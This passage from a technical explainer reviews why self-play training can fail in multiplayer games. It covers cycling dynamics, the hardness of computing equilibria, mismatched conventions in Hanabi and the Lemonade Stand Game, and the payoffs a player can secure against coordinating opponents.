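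Suppose the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors. The second player is losing and eventually switches to paper. Now the first player is losing and switches to scissors. The second then moves to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors, and the first back to rock. The players pass through all six outcomes with a winner and never tie. Each player responds to the other's whole history, and a longer history takes longer to outweigh, so every stage lasts longer than the one before. The average frequencies of the three moves keep swinging and never approach one third each.

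No-regret methods don't solve this problem. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that under regret matching and similar rules, the players' average strategies in this game end up either at the equilibrium or on the same endless cycle. A developer who stops training on the cycle gets a marginal strategy that depends on when training stopped. Regret wouldn't reveal the problem, because it goes to zero even on the cycle. Training scores wouldn't reveal it either, because they are higher on the cycle. The players share one point every round there, but only two thirds of a point on average at the equilibrium, where a third of rounds are ties.

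Keeping regret low prevents a worse failure of fictitious play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a game in which two players earn something only when their actions match. One match gives them payoffs of 1 and √2, and the other gives them √2 and 1. If they start with different actions, fictitious play makes both switch at the same moments, so their actions never match. Each earns nothing, while some fixed action would always have earned at least 0.58 a round on average.

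### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Particular learning rules fail on Shapley's example, and complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives a reason to expect any rule to have trouble. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved in *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with four or more players is complete for the problem class PPAD. Other researchers soon extended the result to three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two.

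PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, every point in a huge network of one-way paths has at most one way in and one way out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

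Unless all PPAD problems are easy, no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every game in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the game's size. A training method is an algorithm, so if each of its updates is quick to compute, there must be games in which it needs enormously many updates or fails to reach an equilibrium. In a later version of their paper, Daskalakis and colleagues present the result as evidence that convergence can take prohibitively long. With the dummy player, the same difficulty arises in three-player zero-sum games. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, however, can be computed in polynomial time, as Ge and colleagues note, so no-regret learners have an easier target.

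The result concerns the worst case, and particular games can be much easier. For example, MacQueen and Wright found that self-play came close to a Nash equilibrium in a small three-player poker game. The result also doesn't rule out slow convergence, so proving that a learning rule never reaches an equilibrium requires a different kind of argument.

### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

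Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, a player may react to everyone's current strategies and to its own payoffs, but not to other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and the continuous-time version of Hedge are uncoupled.

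In one example, three players each have two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. Player 1's equilibrium mixture leaves player 3 indifferent between its two actions, so it depends on player 3's payoffs, not player 1's own.

Suppose an uncoupled rule always finds the equilibrium, and player 1 shifts slightly away from 50/50 while the others stay where they are. The new strategies are the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which only player 3's payoffs have changed. In that game, player 1 must stay put. But player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must stay put in the original game too. The same reasoning applies to the other two players, so no player corrects its own small errors. Under the theorem's smoothness conditions, any direction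 in which errors shrink then comes with another in which they grow. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, which contradicts the assumption.

This partly explains why two-player zero-sum games are special. Each player knows the opponent's payoffs, because they are its own with the opposite sign. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in these games and in two-player potential games. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which some coordination must appear either in the equilibrium or in the process that reaches it.

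The theorem covers deterministic rules that depend only on current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell's follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember some past rounds can find equilibria. Remembering two rounds is enough when an equilibrium in pure strategies exists. A developer could also avoid the restriction to uncoupled rules, because one program runs every seat in self-play and could use every player's payoffs in each update, though regret matching and Hedge do not.

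### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

Sharing all the payoffs would not always solve the problem. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that in one two-player game with three actions each, no deterministic, continuous rule converges to the equilibria, as the paper defines convergence, whatever information the rule uses.

The proof relies on the fact that the equilibria of this game form a closed loop. Its definition of convergence requires some quantity that falls steadily until play reaches an equilibrium and is constant along the loop. Play from every starting point would then have to end up on the loop, so the space of all strategy pairs would have to shrink continuously onto it. This is impossible because a space without holes cannot shrink continuously onto a loop.

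Games like this are rare, since a slight random change to the payoffs almost always breaks the loop into separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues therefore extend the result to approximate equilibria, where it holds for a range of neighbouring games. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), puts the approximation margin at up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The extension also assumes that play stops at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness, as most self-play training does. A rule that jumps to random strategies eventually lands near an equilibrium, but this can take exponentially long.

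Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on the theorem, stress in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that it depends on the strict definition. A simple rule that picks one equilibrium and moves play straight towards it does reach an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. In the loop game, this rule fails the strict definition only because play that starts beside one equilibrium may move to another. But the rule is useless for training because whoever applies it must already know an equilibrium.

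Biggar and colleagues conclude that the real barrier is the work needed to compute each step. They conjecture that if a rule whose steps can be computed quickly converged to equilibrium in every game, all PPAD problems would be easy, even if the rule needed exponentially many steps. They prove versions of this for two families of rules, one of which moves straight toward an equilibrium, but they do not prove it in general. They also show that the most common type of proof in this area is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

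Despite these results, self-play can still converge in a particular class of games, but this has to be proved. Cai and Zheng (2026) do so in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* for a method of training language models. The model gives a user k answers to choose from, and the goal is for users to prefer the best of these to a rival model's single answer as often as possible. Cai and Zheng set this up as a game with k + 1 players, each rewarded when users prefer its answer to all the others. At any equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, drawing k answers from that strategy beats any single-answer rival at least k/(k + 1) of the time, the best rate that any method can guarantee. With k = 1, this is the 50% guarantee of a two-player contest. The guarantee applies at equilibrium, so they separately prove that self-play converges in these games.

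## Equilibria that do not fit together

Suppose every developer found an exact equilibrium in training, then released an agent that plays its part of that equilibrium among agents from other developers. This causes no trouble in two-player zero-sum games, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. In most other games, equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable, so agents that each play one can do badly together.

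### A coordination game

MacQueen and Wright's simplest example has two players who each choose a or b.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a game where two players each score 1 if they choose the same action, a or b, and 0 otherwise, both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. Self-play can settle on either, depending on chance events early in training. If one developer's agent learns a and another's learns b, the two agents score 0 together. Neither developer would see anything wrong during training, because each agent scores 1, the best possible result, with its own training partner.

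MacQueen and Wright call this kind of loss vulnerability. It is a player's payoff with its training partners, minus the lowest payoff it could get if other players from some stated set replaced them:

Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min over s′ in S′ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s′).

Here s is the list of strategies from training, sᵢ is player i's strategy in that list, and S′ is the set of strategies that the new players might use. S′ can include every strategy or only those that self-play could produce. In the coordination game, an agent that learned to play a has a vulnerability of 1, its entire payoff, even if S′ contains only strategies that are optimal with their own training partners.

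### The Lemonade Stand Game

The two players above want the same thing but fail to agree on how to get it. With three players, the same failure occurs in a constant-sum game. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes three sellers who each choose one of twelve places around an island, arranged like the numbers on a clock. A seller's payoff is the distance to the next seller clockwise plus the distance to the next one anticlockwise, and the three payoffs always total 24. Sellers at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn 8, 7 and 9. If two share a place, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share one, each earns 8.

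Sellers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are in equilibrium, because each earns 8 and none can gain by moving. The same is true at 1, 5 and 9, and at 2, 6 and 10. Suppose Alice, Bob and Candy each correctly compute a different one of these equilibria and set up at 12, 1 and 2. Bob earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game, while the other two earn 11 each. Brown and Sandholm use a version in which players can choose any point on a ring. There are infinitely many ways to space three players evenly on the ring, so players who pick an equilibrium separately are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

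Repetition gives players a chance to settle on compatible strategies. Zinkevich and colleagues ran competitions in 2009 and 2010, each with programs from nine teams and games of 100 rounds. Two sellers on opposite sides of the island hold the third to 6 and, as *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) notes, share the other 18. A pair of programs took opposite positions in 67.6% of rounds in the first competition and 96.7% in the second, compared with 22.9% for random play. Programs from different teams can therefore coordinate without communicating, at least when they have many rounds. In a preliminary trial, a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated ones, perhaps because the others could easily adapt to it.

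### Three-player Kuhn poker

Three-player Kuhn poker is a less obvious example. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of four, numbered 1 to 4. Players take turns to check or bet one more chip. After a bet, each of the others must either call by matching it or fold. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins the pot.

Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of exact equilibria for this game. Player 1's strategy is the same throughout the family and always begins with a check. Player 2 may then bluff by betting with a 1 or a 2. Let β be the larger of player 2's two bluffing probabilities, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, and let κ = 1/24 be the probability of each deal. The expected payoffs per hand are

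u₁ = −κ(1/2 + β), u₂ = −κ/2, u₃ = κ(1 + β).

The table converts these to chips per 96 hands. Its last row shows a combination of strategies taken from different equilibria.

| Strategies | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with β = 0 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Equilibrium with β = 1/4 | −3 | −2 | +5 |
| Players 2 and 3 from different equilibria | −2 | −3 | +5 |

Player 2 earns the same at every β, but by bluffing more it moves up to one chip per 96 hands from player 1 to player 3. Player 1 can therefore lose 50% more even when it plays its equilibrium strategy perfectly. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) finds the same freedom in an even smaller game when the pot is large enough, and suggests that it could matter in repeated play. A player could use it to reward one opponent or punish another without lowering its own payoff.

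The last row depends on how player 3 bluffs. In some of the equilibria, player 3 bets half the time with a 1 after the other two have checked. Suppose player 2 holds a 2 and player 1 has folded to player 3's bet. Player 3 is then bluffing one time in five, and a call wins four chips or loses one, so calling breaks even. In one such equilibrium, player 2 calls an eighth of the time. In other equilibria, player 3 never bets with a 1, so a bet in the same situation means that player 3 holds the 4, and every call loses. If player 2 takes its strategy from the equilibrium where it calls an eighth of the time, and player 3 takes its strategy from one where it never bets with a 1, player 2 loses three chips per 96 hands instead of two.

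Szafron and colleagues also find that player 2 can avoid this loss by bluffing equally often with a 1 and a 2, and that player 3 can secure at least four chips per 96 hands by never betting with a 1 after two checks. Both results assume that everyone else also plays a strategy from the family, and they leave open whether the game has other equilibria.

Such strategies can do well in practice, even without a guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, tested these safer choices against ten programs from a university class, whose methods ranged from fixed rules to neural networks. The equilibrium program finished first, winning about 281,000 chips to the runner-up's 254,000. But the test was mild, because the mismatch in the table costs about a hundredth of a chip per hand, and ordinary errors by the class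 programs could easily have mattered more.

Computing an equilibrium isn't the obstacle either in a game this small. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) solves the game in under 2.5 seconds after removing dominated actions.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Mismatches do far more damage in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which two to five players share one score. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint about the colours or numbers in another player's hand, discards a card or plays one. The aim is to build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points, and the third wrongly played card ends the game. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings, such as "play this card now". This is a convention, one of several workable ways to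 coordinate, and it helps only if the other players follow it too.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 two-player Hanabi agents with a leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, with partners from separate training runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

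Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Both score 1 if they pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they score higher. But nothing distinguishes those nine, so agents from two separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out without agreeing beforehand.

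The method, other-play, finds this lever by changing what training rewards. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of two strategies trained together. Other-play maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. An agent that pulls one particular lever of the nine now meets a partner that may pull any of them, and scores 0.11. An agent that pulls the tenth lever scores 0.9. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so each agent trains with its own random relabelling of them. A rule such as "red means discard" then stops working, because the partner may see red as blue.

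Adding other-play raised the average cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training agents to predict whether their own cards are playable raised the score to 22.07, while that extra task without other-play gave 17.65. Scores with training partners stayed near 24 throughout. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

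Other-play requires the developer to know the symmetries in advance. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discover usable symmetries themselves, which also improves cross-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues train a series of agents without using symmetries. Each agent learns to play with the one a level below it. Hu's team had tried a similar idea in 2020 without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at once.

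A simpler change has since worked better. Developers often give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably so that they keep exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made this bonus five to eight times larger, then had the trained agents always choose their most probable action. The table gives the agents' average Hanabi scores.

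| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, self-play scores barely change as players are added, but cross-play scores fall sharply. The large bonus nearly closes the gap between the two, probably because arbitrary signals help little while partners still act partly at random. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same strategies from every starting point.

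Those strategies are not always good. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and the pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses which it is or loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 8 points to show Bob the animal, or quit and take 1 point. If they have not agreed on what the light means, showing the animal is best and earns a net 2 points. But an agent that trains with a partly random Bob learns to quit, because he may guess wrong even after seeing the animal. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

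### Choosing among equilibria

Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory that picks one equilibrium for any game, so that players who apply it separately reach the same answer. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that this answer does not depend on how anyone labels the game, an idea that other-play shares, and that computing it would be infeasible for large games.

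Ignoring labels can lower the players' payoffs. In the coordination game, it leaves only the equilibrium in which both players choose at random, which is worth 0.5 instead of 1. Ganzfried and colleagues discuss a game in which the players also disagree about which equilibrium is better. If a couple go to the opera together, the first partner earns 3 and the second earns 2. If they go to the football together, the first earns 2 and the second earns 3. They earn nothing if they go to different events. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each chooses their favourite event with probability 3/5. They then meet 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each, so both would earn more by always going to the same event.

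Symmetry can also leave ties between plans. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two levers and two rounds, in which two players gain a point each round if they choose the same lever and lose a point otherwise. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. These two plans score equally under other-play, at 0.5 points on average. But if one player plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, they average −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this may explain part of the gap that other-play left in Hanabi.

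They repair the method with a shared tie-breaking rule, which in their experiments is a randomly generated neural network that scores each candidate plan. They prove that the repaired method is optimal when everyone uses the same rule, but they consider it unsatisfactory. Developers who can agree on an arbitrary network have already coordinated in the way the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

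The same objection applies to every selection rule, because a rule helps only if the other players use it too. Hu and colleagues show that other-play is a best response to other-play when agents share no labels. This makes it an equilibrium among training methods, but a developer can't count on others to choose it. An other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever, which self-play agents never pull, so it scores 0 with every one of them. An agent that picked at random among the other nine levers would average 0.11.

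However, agents may coordinate well if their developers agree only on the general training method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used other-play to train Yokai agents with 11 versions of the code, which differed in details such as network type and learning schedule. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error. The result covers only one game and one method.

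Players who don't share a rule can try to communicate. In the coordination game, sending the message "a" would be enough if both players understood and acted on it. If the game repeats, they can also communicate through their moves, by choosing at random until they match and then keeping that action. This takes two rounds on average, but it relies on both players repeating a success, which is itself a convention. People often use context from outside the game. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark, although nothing in the payoffs favours it.

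Another approach is to learn from the players an agent will meet. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of observed behaviour steers self-play towards a group's existing convention, and the developers of some Diplomacy agents later used human games for a similar purpose. Littman helped develop a model for the 2011 Lemonade Stand competition that estimated from past play how many steps ahead the entrants reasoned about one another. It correctly predicted the winning strategies. An agent that learns this way is adapted to the players it has observed, so it can lose its advantage against different ones.

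## What one player can secure against several others

An agent might do well enough with unfamiliar partners if its strategy at least guaranteed a decent minimum payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium strategy does this because it is also a maximin strategy. In most other games, an equilibrium strategy can guarantee far less than the player's equilibrium payoff.

### The stag hunt

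Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has an equilibrium where both hunters hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. Each hunter gets 4 in the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag secures 0, because the other hunter may hunt hare. Hunting hare secures 3. A hunter who chooses stag with probability p gets 3(1 − p) when the other hunts hare, so mixing only lowers the guarantee, and the security level is 3. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4 and gets 3 on average, but this strategy secures only 0.75.

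A guaranteed minimum payoff therefore exists, as it does in every finite game, but equilibrium training doesn't optimize for it. The hunters have no regret at any of the three equilibria, and a developer who compared training scores would pick the one whose strategy guarantees a hunter nothing.

A player's equilibrium payoff is never below its security level. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) gives the standard proof. A player at an equilibrium could switch to a maximin strategy and get at least its security level. The switch cannot raise its payoff, so the equilibrium payoff must already be at least that high. But this holds only while the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. In the stag hunt, a partner who switches to hare lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other hunter's by 4. Even a partner who isn't hostile would switch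 if it doubted the other hunter.

The problem can arise even when a game has only one equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss an example from John Harsanyi:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

At the equilibrium, the row player chooses x with probability 4/5, the column player chooses x half the time, and the row player earns 1.5. The row player's security level is also 1.5, but the row player must choose x with probability 1/4 to guarantee it. The equilibrium strategy guarantees only 0.4, which is the row player's payoff if the column player always chooses y. The column player loses nothing by always choosing y, because x and y both give the column player 1.6 against the row player's equilibrium strategy.

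### The majority vote game

These two games are not zero-sum, but with three players a zero-sum game can have the same problem. Ge and colleagues use an example that goes back to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third player gets −1. The rules treat the players alike and the payoffs add up to zero, so an equal share is 0. All three choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is all three choosing 1.

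Suppose one player chooses 0 with probability a. The result depends on what the other two do:

- If both choose 1, the player is in the minority whenever it chooses 0, so it expects −a.
- If both choose 0, it expects −(1 − a).
- If they choose differently, it always joins a majority and gets 1/2.

The most the player can secure is −1/2, by flipping a coin (a = 1/2). If it always chooses 0, as it does in the all-0 equilibrium, it secures only −1.

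The player can do better if it knows the others' strategies in advance and they randomize independently. Let b and c be their probabilities of choosing 0, and suppose that b + c is at most 1 (if it isn't, swap the names of the actions). Choosing 1 then earns

½[b(1 − c) + c(1 − b)] − bc = (b + c)/2 − 2bc.

Since bc is at most (b + c)²/4, this is at least (b + c)(1 − b − c)/2, which is never negative. Independent opponents therefore cannot hold an informed player below 0.

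If two opponents share a coin flip that the player cannot see, they can hold the player's average payoff to −1/2, even if the player knows their plan. Both choose 0 on heads and 1 on tails, so the player is in the minority half the time whatever it does.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the order of commitment makes no difference. In this example with several opponents, a player who commits first can guarantee a payoff of −1/2, but independent opponents who commit first cannot hold the player below 0. The two sides of von Neumann's equation are equal only if the opponents can randomize together, in which case both are −1/2.

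The security level in the Lemonade Stand Game is also below an equal share. An equal share is 8, but a seller can secure only 6, by picking a place at random. This is because the other two sellers can hold the seller to 6 by standing on opposite sides of the island, which requires neither a shared coin nor secrecy.

### When a player can get an equal share

Ge and colleagues prove two limits on what a player can get in symmetric zero-sum games, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and the others' actions, but not on who the players are. Many games become symmetric if the players draw seats at random.

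Opponents with different strategies can deny a player an equal share even if those strategies never change. In the majority vote game with reversed payoffs, the minority gets 1 and each member of the majority gets −1/2. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the third player is always in the majority and loses 1/2.

Opponents who all use the same strategy can also do this if they can change it freely between rounds. In the majority vote game, both can choose whichever action the player is less likely to pick, so any fixed strategy earns the player −1/2 or worse.

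In a symmetric zero-sum game, a player can get an equal share, which is an expected payoff of 0, when all its opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the player to learn it. Copying that strategy would be enough, because all players have the same expected payoff when they play the same way, and some single action must do at least as well as copying. Both conditions restrict the opponents rather than the game, and Ge and colleagues argue that a large pool of randomly matched players roughly meets them.

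They then give a learning method for each of three speeds of change, with payoffs between −1 and 1:

1. If the opponents never change, the player can use Hedge in its games against them. The best fixed action earns at least 0. With A actions and T games, Hedge's average payoff is very likely to fall short of this by no more than a constant times √(log A / T).
2. If the opponents change slowly, the best action changes too. A method called SAOL runs copies of Hedge over many different stretches of time and relies more on those that have done well. Let V be the sum of the largest changes in any action's expected payoff from one round to the next. SAOL's average falls short of choosing the best action in every round by roughly (V/T)^(1/3), leaving out constants and logarithms.
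3. If the opponents change somewhat faster, the player can repeat whatever one of them did in the previous round. This loses at most (V + 1)/T per round on average.

If payoffs shift by 0.001 per round, copying loses about 0.001 per round, while SAOL's error term is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. But copying is designed only to break even, and SAOL can gain from the opponents' mistakes. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either error term by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

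All three methods use observations of the actual opponents. Self-play from scratch uses none, so in the majority vote game a player trained this way cannot know which of the two actions the opponents have settled on.

### Self-play against fixed opponents

Ge and colleagues tested this in the majority vote game with two opponents who each chose action 1 in 51% of games. They compared Hedge with simplified versions of the self-play methods behind leading poker, Mahjong and Diplomacy programs. Some started from the opponents' strategy, and some also penalized the learner for moving away from it. The table shows where 100 training runs of each method ended.

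| Method | Always chooses 0 | Always chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% | 48% |
| Self-play from the opponents' strategy | 48% | 52% |
| The same, with the largest penalty | 42% | 58% |
| Hedge against the opponents | 0% | 100% |

Against these opponents, always choosing 1 wins about 0.01 per game, and always choosing 0 loses about 0.01. Knowing the opponents' strategy hardly helped self-play, because after the first step the learner was again playing against copies of itself. The opponents' near-even mix is close to the point where self-play switches from reaching one equilibrium to reaching the other, so small random differences determined which one it reached.

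The second game has 30 players and much larger losses. Each player chooses A, B or C. If more than a fifth of the players choose A, then B beats A and C, and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats A and B, and B beats A. Each player collects one point in total, taken equally from the players whose actions it beats. The 29 opponents chose A about 40% of the time, B 60% and C almost never.

Hedge learned to choose B and averaged 1.00, while all the self-play methods learned to choose C and averaged −12.67. In self-play, every player is a copy of the learner, so their strategies all change together, and once few of them choose A, C becomes the best action. Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium. Against the actual opponents, the learner was usually the only player who chose C, so it lost a point to each of about a dozen A players and also supplied a share of the points the B players collected.

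Ge and colleagues designed this game to expose the weakness, so the result doesn't show how often self-play fails like this. They also gave Hedge the opponents' exact strategy, which a developer would normally have to estimate. Hedge got more than an equal share only because its opponents' strategy stayed fixed, so it had no guarantee against other opponents. In the majority vote game, opponents trained to beat Hedge's strategy held it to −1, the same as the self-play strategies.

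### Planned and unplanned coordination

How far opponents can push a player down depends on how well they coordinate. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied this from the opponents' side, as a team with a shared payoff that faces a single adversary who loses whatever the team wins. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, distinguish three levels of coordination:

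- Without a plan, each member responds only to what the others already do. The result is some Nash equilibrium, possibly a poor one for the team.
- With a plan but no shared randomness, the members choose their strategies together and then randomize independently. The combination that guarantees the team the most is its part of a team-maximin equilibrium, which is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team.
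- With a plan and shared randomness, the team acts as a single player, and the minimax theorem applies.

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, shows the difference between the second and third levels with three pennies. Two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The team wins 1 from the opponent if all three match, and nothing otherwise. If the teammates choose heads with independent probabilities x and y, the opponent can hold them to the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y), which is at most 1/4. If both teammates instead follow a shared coin flip that the opponent can't see, they match the opponent half the time, which guarantees them an average of 1/2.

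Basilico and colleagues prove that when payoffs run from 0 to 1, shared randomness can multiply a team's guarantee by up to m^(n−2), where n is the number of players, including the adversary, and m is the number of actions each has. The maximum factor is 2 for the penny game, which matches Farina's figures, and 81 for six players with three actions each. A team with no plan can do even worse, because its worst Nash equilibrium can be worse than the team-maximin equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor, even with two teammates who have two actions each.

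Teammates can easily arrange shared randomness. Farina points out that they could seed random number generators from a common clock without exchanging a message, and colluding poker players could do the same. Shared randomness matters against a player who can learn the teammates' strategies and respond. They don't need it against a player with a fixed strategy, because some fixed combination of actions does the most damage. In the majority vote game, for instance, they only need to choose the same action.

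Harmful coordination can also arise without a plan. The programs in the Lemonade Stand competitions were written separately, each to maximize its own score, but whenever two of them took opposite sides of the island, the third got only its security level.

The best plan for a team is hard to find. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, note that even approximating a team-maximin equilibrium is intractable in general. This difficulty gives a player little protection, because opponents can do serious damage without the best plan. If the teammates share randomness, a linear program finds their best strategy, but its size grows exponentially with the number of teammates.

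### Treating everyone else as one adversary

A developer could train an agent against a single imaginary opponent who controls every other player and wants only to minimize the agent's payoff. This turns any game into a two-player zero-sum game. No-regret self-play then finds a strategy whose guarantee holds against any coalition, however well it coordinates. The developer needs to know only the agent's own payoffs, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium the other players have learned.

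The guarantee is valid, but it may be too low to be useful. In the majority vote game, this agent flips a coin every round. Against two opponents who always choose 1, it loses 1/2 per round on average, although it could break even by copying them. In Hanabi, a hostile partner could end the game early by playing cards that don't fit, so the guaranteed score is close to zero however well the agent plays. An agent trained to maximize that score would learn almost nothing about playing with a cooperative partner.

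The approach also gives up gains from cooperation. In the stag hunt, two agents trained this way both hunt hare and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 4 each by both hunting stag. Ganzfried calls maximin play exceedingly conservative because it assumes the others will hurt the player even at their own expense.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that cautious players can still do better than equilibrium players. In one of their games, the equilibrium strategy guarantees 2.5 and the maximin strategy guarantees 5.5. Two maximin players earn 6.125 each when they meet, while two equilibrium players earn 5.75 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player slightly less. In another game, with two equilibria, players who pick between the equilibria at random average 1.75, although each could have guaranteed 2. These games are selected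 examples, and across all symmetric games with three actions and ranked outcomes, Hargreaves Heap and Seven found that neither approach did better overall.

Game-playing programs give a more practical test. Paranoid search assumes that all opponents have joined forces against the player. The main alternative, Maxⁿ, assumes that each player pursues its own score. Paranoid can often look further ahead because treating the game as two-sided lets it skip irrelevant lines of play. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, tested both in eight board games for three or four players, with 10 seconds per move. Each program played thousands of matches against Maxⁿ opponents. Scores run from −100 (losing every match) to 100 (winning every match), and an average player in a three-player game without draws would score −33.

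Paranoid scored −33.5 on average and Maxⁿ −32.7, a difference within the margin of error, but results varied widely between games. Paranoid was among the best methods in four of the eight games, including Blokus, where it scored −37 to Maxⁿ's −47. In a four-player version of Othello, it scored −81 to Maxⁿ's −48. Cohen-Solal's own method, which keeps the assumption of separate interests but concentrates its search on the most promising lines, averaged −16.5 and lost to Paranoid only in Blokus. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) cites earlier studies in which Paranoid did better than Maxⁿ in four-player chess but worse in three-player Chinese Checkers.

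These tests measure average results against opponents who were not colluding, so they show how much a player loses by wrongly assuming collusion, but not how much that assumption helps against a real coalition.

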